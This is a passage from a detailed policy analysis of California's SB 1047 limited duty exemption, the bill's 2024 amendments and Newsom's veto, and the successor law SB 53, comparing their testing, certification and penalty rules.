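The exemption could still have worked for models well behind the leading ones. Anthropic's tests distinguished Sonnet 4 from Opus 4 fairly clearly, even though the company released them together. If tests can do that, a law can exempt the weaker model and still cover the stronger one. Mowshowitz saw this as the exemption's main benefit.

But the easiest route, the comparison with a reference model before training, would have become less useful over time. If the leading models had stopped qualifying in mid-2025 and Sonnet 4 was the strongest exempt model, a company starting in late 2026 could have used this route only for a model no more capable than Sonnet 4. Few companies would spend over $100 million on computing to build a model that far behind. Noncovered models could also have served as references, but only until they approached GPT-5's level and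 stopped being manifestly harmless.

Once it became hard to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models, most developers of weaker models would have had to take on the full duties and test their models after training, as the leading developers did. Greenblatt's description of a few companies testing while everyone else relied on them fits only the years before that.

### Whether voluntary caution would have carried over to the law

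Anthropic and OpenAI both had results they could have presented as reassuring, but both chose the stricter treatment, contrary to what Greenblatt had feared. Anthropic did so even though the result of its planning trial had not crossed the company's own threshold.

These decisions were voluntary, though, and fairly easy to make. Anthropic had decided to build its new protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them. Both companies run their models on computers they control, so they could add monitoring and keep selling access. Neither risked a state penalty by admitting doubt. The bill might have made developers more careful by requiring them to send the state their methods and results under penalty of perjury, but it would also have given them a legal reason to want to rule out dangerous capabilities.

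That reason would have been strongest for companies that publish their models' weights, because in practice they would have needed the exemption to release a covered model. There is less evidence about how such companies would have tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and, for only one of them, Anthropic, listed a trial of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. It listed none for Meta or DeepSeek, which both published weights, or for xAI, which had just trained the largest model known.

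## The June 2024 committee decision to abolish the exemption

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, abolished the exemption at its hearing on 18 June 2024. The committee's analysis lists the abolition among amendments that "clarify and strengthen" the bill, and gives two reasons for it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which opposed the whole bill, objected that developers had to judge a model before it existed. The committee itself reasoned that a bill that treats all models above a threshold as risky should not exempt some of them.

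### The catch-22 argument

CalChamber had written to the committee that SB 1047 would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether. Its argument had three steps:

1. A developer must decide before training whether its model qualifies for the exemption.
2. It cannot decide without testing the model, which means training it first.
3. It cannot train the model until it has decided.

CalChamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". The committee quoted the letter at length and agreed that developers were in an impossible position.

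CalChamber was objecting to a requirement that had been optional for at least seven weeks. Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, a developer "may" decide before training whether its model qualified, and the word had been "may" since 16 April. CalChamber wrote its letter after 5 June, since it quotes the "reasonable assurance" wording that was added to the exemption that day.

The second step holds for the most capable model at the time, but the developer of a weaker model could compare it with a reference model instead of testing it. The third step was wrong under every draft of the bill. A developer that had not decided whether its model qualified for the exemption could start training once it had met the duties for models without one, and could claim the exemption later if its tests went well. CalChamber said developers needed to train a model in a controlled environment before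 they could judge it, but the bill already let them do that.

The June text had only one rule that could have stopped a training run, which barred developers from starting while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. That rule would have been hard to apply to a model that had not been built yet, but it depended on the risk left after precautions, and a developer did not need an exemption to satisfy it.

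CalChamber was right only that the first developer to reach a new level of capability could not be exempt in advance. It had no earlier model to compare its own with, so it had to pay for the precautions even if its model later turned out to be harmless. That was a real cost, but the developer could still train its model.

The committee described only the exemption that developers could claim before training a model. The committee found it confusing that developers should assess a model "before it exists", and did not mention that they could also qualify by testing a finished model. But the clause allowing this appears ten pages later in the same document, where the committee reprinted it to strike it out.

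This omission matters because the catch-22 argument, even if it had been sound, would have justified deleting only the exemption before training. It does not apply to a developer that has already trained and tested its model. If only the exemption before training had been deleted, leading developers could still have qualified for an exemption by testing their models, and developers with less capable models would have had to test theirs too.

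Simplicity was a better reason for removing the exemption than the catch-22, because the clause was easy to misread. MultiState, which was tracking 643 AI bills that month, wrote that developers would qualify for the exemption by providing safeguards such as security protections and a shutdown capability. Those were actually the duties of developers without an exemption. Bauer-Kahan, a former regulatory lawyer, said at the hearing that her committee wanted a bill "that is clear that people can actually follow", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

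### Whether the bill should exempt some large models

The committee's other reason applied to exemptions both before and after training. The analysis argued that the bill assumes advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it "makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models".

"Fully" was an exaggeration, since exempt developers kept a few light duties, but the argument's premise is weaker. A defender of the exemption could reply that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order, was only a rough filter. Crossing it did not show that a model was dangerous. It was a good reason to test a model, but not to hold a model that passed to the same duties as one that failed. One page earlier, the committee had conceded that models of this size might turn out to be harmless.

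The committee instead had the Frontier Model Division update the computing threshold by regulation every year from 2027, partly so that the division would not be overwhelmed with paperwork about harmless models. The division could not change the $100 million cost threshold.

But a size threshold cannot separate two models of the same size. If the division had raised it to 10^27 operations, the bill would not have covered any of the three hypothetical developers described earlier, which used 1.5, 2 and 3 × 10^26. That includes Developer C, with its dangerous biological model. If the division had left the threshold alone, all three would have had the full duties, including Developer B with its weaker general model. The exemption was at least meant to distinguish between such models. The new remedy would also have come too late for models trained in 2026, the first year of civil penalties.

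A witness against the bill, whose San Diego company forecasts the weather for farmers, wineries and conservation groups, unintentionally gave a good example. According to CalMatters' transcript, the witness accepted that the bill would not cover the company's current model, but could imagine the company one day spending $100 million to train a better one. The witness feared being liable if an arsonist used a forecast to pick a dry day.

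That liability was unlikely, because anyone can look up whether a day will be dry. The paperwork was a more realistic worry. Under the 5 June text, the company could probably have claimed an exemption before training, since a model that only forecasts the weather would do worse than a harmless chatbot on any general benchmark. The committee removed the exemption at the same hearing, and nobody mentioned that the witness might have wanted to keep it.

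The committee could have made a stronger case for abolition. The exemption gave developers the most relief when they knew least about the model, and other developers could then rely on the result. The committee mentioned self-certification and quoted the AI company employees' warning about financial incentives, but it never connected either to its decision on the exemption.

### What replaced the exemption

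The committee printed a full replacement text with its analysis, and the amended bill followed on 20 June. Every developer of a covered model now had to adopt safety measures before training and assess the model's risks before using or releasing it. The standard remained reasonable assurance until August, when reasonable care replaced it.

The new text also dropped the definition of "hazardous capability" and instead used the test of whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm". The committee presented this as a simplification, because the old definition of critical harm had only pointed to a list inside the definition of hazardous capability. But it also changed what developers had to show, because a model's risk depends on its safeguards and on who can use it, as well as on what it can do. To get the exemption, a developer had needed to show that the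 model itself was harmless. Under the new wording, a developer could rely on weak capabilities, strong safeguards or both, though a successful showing no longer brought an exemption.

The table compares the main rules in the California Legislature's 5 June text with those in the replacement that the committee proposed.

| | 5 June text | Committee's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Models under the full duties | Covered models without an exemption | All covered models |
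| What the protocol had to assure | No hazardous capability, or safeguards that prevent unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm |
| Starting to train | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | No separate ban, but a duty to take reasonable measures against such risks |
| Tests by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities | Required | Not mentioned, though the tests had to assess the risks of post-training modifications |
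| Safety margin in the tests | Required | Not mentioned |
| Official guidance | Developers had to implement it | Developers had to consider it |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Auditor's certificate required from 2028 |

The replacement was therefore not stricter in every respect. It added duties for developers of harmless models but removed some of the most specific testing requirements for the leading developers. The audits would have partly made up for this, but not until 2028.

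The committee also closed what it called a loophole for derivative models. Under the 5 June text, a developer could have copied its finished model onto other hardware and argued that the copy was a derivative, which was free of most duties. The new text made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

### The new test for critical harm

The committee deleted the "significantly more difficult" comparison, and with it the baseline that could have risen with each exempt model.

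In place of the exemption, the committee excluded harms caused or enabled by information from a model "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". It admitted that this was imperfect. Advanced AI would in effect gain some of the protections that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that largely shields them from liability for what their users post. The information online might also have originally come from another advanced model. The California Legislature's 3 July text addressed the second problem by requiring that the information be accessible from sources other than a covered model.

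The exclusion covered only information. If a model carried out part of an attack itself, the new text did not require considering how easily the attacker could have managed without it. Under a literal reading, a model that saved an attacker one afternoon of work might have "enabled" the resulting harm. Courts could have avoided this outcome by asking whether the risk was unreasonable. The California Legislature's final text narrowed the wording to harms that a model caused or "materially enabled".

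The committee's replacement text was also slightly circular, because it required developers to assess a covered model before "using" it, and testing a model requires using it. A sensible court would have read the clause to allow testing, but the final text removed the doubt by exempting use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

Some of the old language remained in July. The California Legislature's text still required the protocol to address the possibility that a model could be used to make modifications or another model "in a manner that may generate hazardous capabilities", although the bill no longer defined that term.

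### More certificates under penalty of perjury

Removing the exemption increased the number of sworn statements developers had to make. A developer that was exempt before training would have signed one certificate explaining why its model qualified. Under the committee's text, every developer had to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a covered model, and again each year while the model remained in use or available. A model on the market for three years would need about four certificates instead of one.

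The yearly certificate also became more detailed. The officer who signed it would have had to describe how they had checked the company's compliance, which documents they had reviewed, and which outside parties they had relied on. This would have made it harder to sign without checking, but it also gave critics such as Andreessen Horowitz more to object to.

### How Wiener, the sponsors and industry responded

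Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the start of the hearing, "including the removal of limited duty exemption". CalMatters' transcript records no explanation from him, and the subject did not come up again in the debate. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice and Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, both representing sponsors of the bill, testified in favour of it without mentioning the change.

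Their other arguments suggest why they did not defend the exemption. Wiener said that the large AI companies were already doing safety evaluations or planned to, and Kagan noted that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar steps in Seoul a month earlier. If every company covered by the bill would test its models anyway, an exemption from testing was of little use. It was fair to expect the leading companies to test, but the exemption available before training was mainly useful to less advanced developers.

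CalChamber, which was in "strong opposition" to the bill, remained dissatisfied after the committee removed the exemption. Its representative, Ronak Daylami, told the committee that the amendments were the most substantial so far and had turned the bill into "a more straightforward list of requirements". But she thought they did very little about the group's fundamental concerns, and she still complained of "impossible pre-training requirements", according to CalMatters' transcript. CalChamber had argued that the exemption was impossible to obtain, and the committee responded by abolishing it and keeping the duties.

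Daylami's complaint had some basis. Before training, a developer still had to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The protocol could include tests to run during training, conditions for a shutdown and security for the weights, so the developer did not need to know in advance what the model could do. It still had to show that the plan would work on a model it had not yet trained.

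Short notice may have helped the change pass with so little discussion. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, said that the day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the amendments did, and that he had not had time to hear from everyone affected. Daylami was also still reviewing the amendments. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timetable and said her staff had been sending emails late into the night.

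Context Fund was also unimpressed the following month, writing in its summary of the 3 July version that the revision introduced the $100 million threshold "but does little else" and that many earlier analyses of the bill's effects still applied. The summary did not mention the exemption's removal.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected most developers to use the exemption, thought its removal was a mistake. He wrote that the change probably made compliance notably more expensive and, as far as he could tell, did not improve safety. He expected costs to rise substantially for companies behind the frontier, which could no longer avoid the duties by pointing to a stronger exempt model. He became less certain that the bill was good but still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

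Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated for the committee that testing the models then available took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, according to CalMatters' transcript. METR took no position on the bill. For Developer B, which spent $120 million on computing, a $5 million testing programme would have added about 4 percent to that amount.

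Besides testing, B would have had to pay for security against sophisticated attackers, a shutdown capability, a protocol, yearly certificates and, from 2028, an outside auditor. The committee said the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and that companies already claimed to follow similar procedures. The law firm Orrick (2024) described the requirements that July as "substantial compliance obligations". Both descriptions may be right, since a company that already protected and tested its models would have had much less to add than one starting from nothing.

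Greenblatt also thought a developer could limit the damage by making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, on the grounds that its model was too weak to be dangerous. The new text allowed this, because a model that gives attackers no useful help poses little risk even if all its safeguards fail. B could have written a short protocol, run the tests and explained that its model was weaker than others already known to be harmless. It would still have had to repeat its reviews and certificates every year, which Greenblatt thought pointless.

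He was probably right about developers like B, whose models really were weaker than others that had passed good tests, so checking them again would rarely have found anything. But he concluded too quickly that the change brought no safety benefit. Developer C might have claimed an exemption before training and released its biological model without testing what it could do with a virus. The replacement text required C to assess that danger first.

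## The August 2024 change to reasonable care, and the veto

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on 15 August 2024 with a long list of amendments from Wiener, eight weeks after the exemption was removed. The amendments changed the duties that now applied to every developer of a covered model, and what the state could do to a developer that neglected them, but they did not restore the exemption.

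### The amendments of 15 August

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main ones were:

- Developers had to take "reasonable care" where the bill had previously asked for "reasonable assurance".
- Officers no longer signed under penalty of perjury. They filed a statement of compliance with the Attorney General, and existing law on false documents covered any lies in it.
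- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, took over its work of updating the computing threshold, issuing guidance and regulating auditors.
- Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Brookings described the replacement for perjury as ordinary civil liability for lying to the government in writing, and doubted that much would change, because perjury convictions are so rare. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that lying to the government on official forms is usually a crime anyway, so a dishonest officer might still have faced charges under another law. But critics could no longer say that SB 1047 itself threatened developers with prison.

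The limit on penalties mattered more. Brookings called it the most significant amendment and thought it greatly reduced the bill's protection. Under the June text, Developer B, the hypothetical company that spent $120 million on computing, could have owed up to $12 million for training a model without a required safety protocol, even if nothing went wrong. After the August change, it would have owed nothing unless the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order B to write the protocol, but Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, and a missing protocol for a weak model would rarely meet that test.

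The California Legislature's final text allowed penalties for a violation that injured one person or damaged some property. Brookings and Mowshowitz both wrote as if penalties required a critical harm, which was a higher threshold.

### What Anthropic had asked for

Many of the changes followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter.

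Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and still found it ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience of building AI models might do worse, and the law would then force everyone to follow the agency's mistakes. Anthropic wanted companies to publish their protocols and experiment with them. A developer would share the liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

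In the letter, Anthropic also answered the comparison between AI models and computers that Dean Ball had made in the spring. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. But AI developers can in principle train a model to refuse to take part in destruction, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable measures against them.

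The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request | Adopted? |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or unfollowed protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: penalties were limited, but courts could still issue orders over any violation |
| Leave the content of protocols to developers | Partly: the bill listed what a protocol had to cover, and developers chose the details |
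| Count the protocol's quality as evidence of reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though its main duties moved elsewhere |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Yes |
| Stop requiring full details of every test before training | Yes: developers would record specific tests before release |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: the bill adopted only the $10 million figure |
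| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

Anthropic did not ask for "reasonable care" to replace "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill. It had criticised the requirement that tests give "reasonable assurance", but it used "reasonable care" only for the question of liability after a catastrophe. Wiener's amendments went further and applied reasonable care to the developer's duties from the start. Anthropic also did not ask for the exemption to be restored. It built some of the most capable models, so it would have gained little from a rule that mainly helped companies with less capable ones.

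On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the version it had proposed and the original. It believed, but was not certain, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to check compliance with a standard as vague as "reasonable care". It also thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

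House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but that its underlying design still had "substantial problems".

### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the test from what a developer had good grounds to believe about its model to how the developer behaved. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, and it means taking the precautions that a sensible person would have taken in the same situation.

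The California Legislature's final text required a developer, before releasing a model, to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards to prevent" the model and any derivatives from "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Before training, the developer needed a protocol that, if it worked, would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk" of such harm.

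The two standards differ when a developer runs every test that its competitors run and the results are ambiguous, as they were for Claude Opus 4. Reasonable assurance required good grounds to believe that the model and its safeguards together posed no unreasonable risk. A developer that could not be confident in its safeguards either would fail that standard, however hard it had tried. Under reasonable care, a court would ask what a sensible developer would have done about the ambiguity, which might include running more tests, strengthening safeguards or delaying the release. A developer that did the same would meet its duty even if some doubt remained.

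Cost also matters more under reasonable care. A sensible developer might skip a precaution that cost far more than the damage it was expected to prevent. Mowshowitz considered this weighing of costs and benefits a strength of the new standard. The older standard left some room for considering cost, because it required assurance only against "unreasonable" risks, but a developer that spent sensibly on precautions still needed that assurance.

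The difference was smaller at release. The final text separately barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this ban did not mention care. Read literally, it applied even to a developer that had taken every sensible precaution and failed to notice the risk. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known, which would have brought the ban close to reasonable care. But the Attorney General could have argued for the literal reading.

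The table sets the two standards beside the exemption.

| | Exemption, until June | Reasonable assurance, June to August | Reasonable care, from August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to show | The model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one | Good grounds to believe that the model posed no unreasonable risk | It took the precautions a sensible developer would take |
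| Who judged first | The developer | The developer | The developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2026 |
| Who settled a dispute | A court | A court | A court |
| When penalties could begin | Before any harm | Before any harm | After harm, or when a threat was imminent |
| Role of the protocol | Set the tests for an exemption after training | Had to provide the assurance | Evidence of whether the developer took care |

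A jury judging reasonable care after a disaster already knows that the precautions failed, and may find it hard to believe that a sensible developer would have missed the danger. The standard could therefore be stricter in court than its wording suggests.

### The safety protocol as evidence

The California Legislature's final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

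- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not escape liability just by producing a long document and was not automatically negligent if the document had a gap.

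The comparison with other developers rewarded companies for keeping up with the best. If four developers spend weeks testing their models with outside experts and a fifth gives its model a multiple-choice exam, the fifth's protocol is inferior. But if all five use only the exam, each can say its protocol is comparable to the others'. Mowshowitz acknowledged the worry that an industry's normal practice might be reckless. The word "conclusive" offered some protection, since a court could still find that all five had been careless.

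Developers would also have had to publish their protocols, with redactions to protect trade secrets, confidential information and public safety. Outsiders could hardly have compared the protocols otherwise. *Guide to SB 1047* says that developers would have had to publish their test results too, but the final text only required them to record and keep the results. The public would have seen only the results included in the published version of the yearly audit report.

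### Strong evidence of a weak model under each rule

Suppose Developer B has good evidence that its model is weak. Outside experts have spent six weeks trying to bring out dangerous abilities, and the model has given them almost no help beyond what they could find with a search engine.

Under the 5 June text, B could have certified this evidence, become exempt and dropped most of its duties.

Under reasonable care, the same evidence lightens B's duties but does not remove them. B has to assess whether its model is "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and it can conclude that the model is not. It then needs only "appropriate" safeguards, which may be very few for such a model. But B must still maintain its security, shutdown capability and yearly paperwork, as the June amendments already required. It must now also publish its protocol and pay for a yearly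 audit starting in 2026 instead of 2028.

Mowshowitz wrote that a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous could "be on your way". Such a developer could release its model, but would still have paperwork to do. He expected the audits to cost no more than 1 percent of what the developer had spent on computing, and cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit being available for under $500,000. At $500,000 each, three yearly audits would cost B $1.5 million, or 1.25 percent. For a company of B's size, having to repeat everything each year would probably have been more of a nuisance than the price.

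If someone used B's model in an attack a year after release, by a method nobody had foreseen, the exemption would have protected B from penalties, provided it had considered every foreseeable risk. Under reasonable care, B's main defence would be its six weeks of testing, and that defence would probably succeed. If B's tests had been careless, B would have been worse off under the exemption, because it would have breached every duty it had skipped. Under reasonable care, B would have to answer for the bad tests, but it would at least have had a protocol and security in place.

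The August text also gave developers of weak models a defence that resembled the old definition of a hazardous capability. A model now had to "materially" enable a harm, which Mowshowitz took to mean that it contributed significantly and made a real difference to the outcome. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be responsible if an attacker modified a safe model to make it dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The new wording restored part of the comparison with what an attacker could do without the model, which the committee had deleted in June.

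### Less rigour and more legal certainty

Brookings concluded that the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care probably made the safety standard less rigorous but more legally certain. Reasonable assurance likely required more care and more confidence, but few courts had used it, while reasonable care has centuries of precedent.

The first half of that judgement seems right, though the limit on penalties probably reduced safety more than the change of wording did. A developer that expects no fine until something goes wrong can take the chance that nothing will. The gain in certainty is easier to overstate. Judges know how to assess whether a driver or a doctor was careful, but in 2024 they had almost no cases about how to test an AI model for help with biological weapons. Developers would have known the legal standard but not what a court would require to meet it.

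Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that AI developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the amended bill mostly clarified how to meet an existing duty. It is therefore hard to argue that the final standard was impossible to meet. According to Mowshowitz, the main thing the bill still added was openness. Developers would have had to write down their plans, publish them and let auditors check them, and the Attorney General, as well as the victims, could have sued after a disaster.

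He called the amended bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He would have preferred a stronger one, and found it "rather scary" to impose serious fines only after a potential catastrophe. But he thought the changes had reduced the bill's costs much more than its benefits. Above all, he wanted any law to let the public see what the leading developers were doing.

### Newsom's veto

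Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to its use of size to decide which models to regulate, a feature of the bill since February. He wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or to evaluate their "actual risks regardless of these factors". He did not mention reasonable care, perjury or the exemption.

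Newsom thought that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and that a law that did not cover them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

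Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The complaint about size was fair about which models the bill covered, but less fair about what it required of their developers. Developers had to test any model over the threshold for dangerous abilities, and the final text required security "appropriate in light of the risks". Mowshowitz had made this point in *Guide to SB 1047* a few weeks earlier.

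Mowshowitz's reply to the veto was much angrier. He argued that regulating uses could not prevent a catastrophe, because people can quickly turn a capable general model to almost any purpose, and nobody can recall its weights after publication. A terrorist would not obey a rule about high-risk settings. This argument is strong for the harms SB 1047 listed, but weaker for the other harms Newsom had in mind, such as bad decisions about people's lives, where the company using the system is usually easy to find and regulate.

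### Whether the exemption would have answered the veto

Mowshowitz's reply also came closest to linking the veto with the lost exemption. He wrote that SB 1047 had targeted only "relative capabilities", meaning what a model added to the tools people already had, and that this had been truer before opponents "forcibly removed" what he called the limited duty exception. Opponents had attacked the exemption, but a committee that supported the bill removed it, with Wiener's agreement. Mowshowitz did not claim that keeping it would have met Newsom's objection. It might have, but this is an inference, and the case for it is mixed.

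The exemption did address one of Newsom's complaints, because it meant that size alone did not decide how strictly the bill treated a model. An exemption claimed after training would also have rested on tests of the finished model, which is close to the evidence-based approach Newsom said he wanted.

But it would have done little for the rest of his message:

- The exemption could only release models from the bill. A small biological model below the threshold would have stayed outside it, however dangerous it was.
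- It applied to models and not to their uses. A company that used the most capable model in the world to answer customers' questions about parking would have been performing a basic function, but the model's developer would still have had the full duties if it could not rule out a hazardous capability.
- It deliberately ignored the setting. A developer had to consider what its model could do after strangers had removed the safeguards, even if the company itself sold the model only for harmless work.

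Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Mowshowitz noted that the governor had warned about the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before he complained that it left out small models. Mowshowitz thought lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions or worry about the industry explained the veto better, and he found only one person, Dean Ball, who accepted even part of the veto message as sincere. If Newsom was mainly worried about the industry, the limited duty exemption might have reassured him by lowering costs for companies behind the frontier. But the Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill just as firmly when it included the exemption, and restoring it would have revived the complaint that nobody could honestly sign the certificate.

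At most, the exemption would have given Wiener a better reply to half of Newsom's argument. To answer the other half, the legislature would have had to extend the bill to small models, which many of its critics feared more than anything in the text Newsom vetoed.

After the veto, developers still owed the ordinary duty of reasonable care, but the bill's protocols, audits and state enforcement did not take effect. Newsom then convened a working group to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which was by then considering Wiener's next bill.

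## California's SB 53: disclosure without an exemption

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law, also by Wiener, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with no exemption for a model that its developer can show to be harmless. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener based it on a report that Newsom had requested from a group of experts in September 2024.

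### The California Report on thresholds and outside checks

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sets out eight principles for regulating the most capable models, without arguing for or against any bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more about their safety practices and tests, and outsiders can check those disclosures. It describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to keep the power to change a threshold's value or replace the metric it uses.

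None of the eight principles proposes an exemption for models that pass safety tests, but part of the group's reasoning would support one. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the group's conclusion that a compute threshold may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Such a filter implies a closer look afterwards, and SB 1047 would have exempted some models after that step. The group also advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. SB 1047's old definition of a hazardous capability was meant to measure much the same thing.

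Other parts of the report count against the exemption as written in SB 1047. The group thought developers alone were "simply inadequate" judges of their technology's risks. It argued that outside evaluators are more numerous, come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. This is a good objection to an exemption that developers grant themselves, but not to one that an independent tester must confirm.

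### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

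A developer cannot exempt its model from SB 53 by proving it harmless. The definitions do not depend on what a model can do in biology or cyberattacks, and the law has no certificate, test or application that would exempt a model. A developer can avoid coverage only by using less computing power or by building something too narrow to count as a foundation model. If its revenue falls, it has fewer duties but is still covered.

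SB 53's narrowness rule probably excludes the most dangerous of the three hypothetical models, Developer C's, which reads only DNA and protein sequences. C would be covered only if a court decided that its model's biological tasks were varied enough to make it a foundation model. SB 1047 would have covered the model, but might have exempted it through a poorly designed comparison.

SB 53 also dropped the $100 million cost test. If 10^26 operations cost about $37 million by the end of 2026, as estimated earlier, SB 53 will then cover some models that SB 1047 would not have. It has no rule for derivative models either. A company is a frontier developer only if it uses enough computing power itself to pass the threshold, so a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model does not qualify.

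### The exclusion clause in the July draft

An earlier draft of SB 53 did let large developers exclude models that did not pose material catastrophic risks. According to the committee's July analysis, a developer's safety protocol had to explain "how, if at all," the developer excluded such models. The developer would have chosen the criteria and published them with its reasons. It would not have needed to send the state a certificate or compare the model with a reference model.

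The committee's July amendments made this exclusion harder to use. It had covered models that "do not pose" such risks, and the committee narrowed it to models "incapable of" posing them. A developer could have argued under the draft wording that its safeguards made a capable model safe. The amended wording required the model itself to be too weak to pose the risks, which is close to what SB 1047's exemption had required.

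The September version dropped the clause, probably because it was no longer necessary. The July draft had covered all of a large developer's foundation models, including small ones, so it needed a way to exclude the harmless ones. The September version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excluded small models automatically. This explanation is inferred from the two texts, as the committee's list of changes mentions the new compute limit for models but not the deleted clause.

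### Duties of large and smaller developers

The table shows how the law's duties depend on a company's revenue.

| Duty | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes, with a yearly review |
| Publish a report by the time a new model is released | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
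| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Warn the authorities of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about following its framework | No | Yes |
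| Maximum civil penalty under the law | None | $1 million per violation |

The framework is the successor to SB 1047's safety and security protocol. It must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds when a model reaches them, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which tests to run. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

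Compliance can still be easier for a weak model. If a large developer tests a model and finds it well below all the thresholds in its framework, the framework may require no special safeguards. The developer then summarises the tests and releases the model. It gets much of the practical relief that SB 1047's exemption offered, but it still has to publish its reasons and file its reports.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large developer may release a risky model if its own framework allows the release and the developer describes the risk honestly. The developer may also loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

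The penalty clause in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the online archive AGORA, applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have duties but face no civil penalty unless another law supplies one. Developer A's maximum penalty for a first violation was $30 million under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it would be $1 million if A's revenue is above $500 million.

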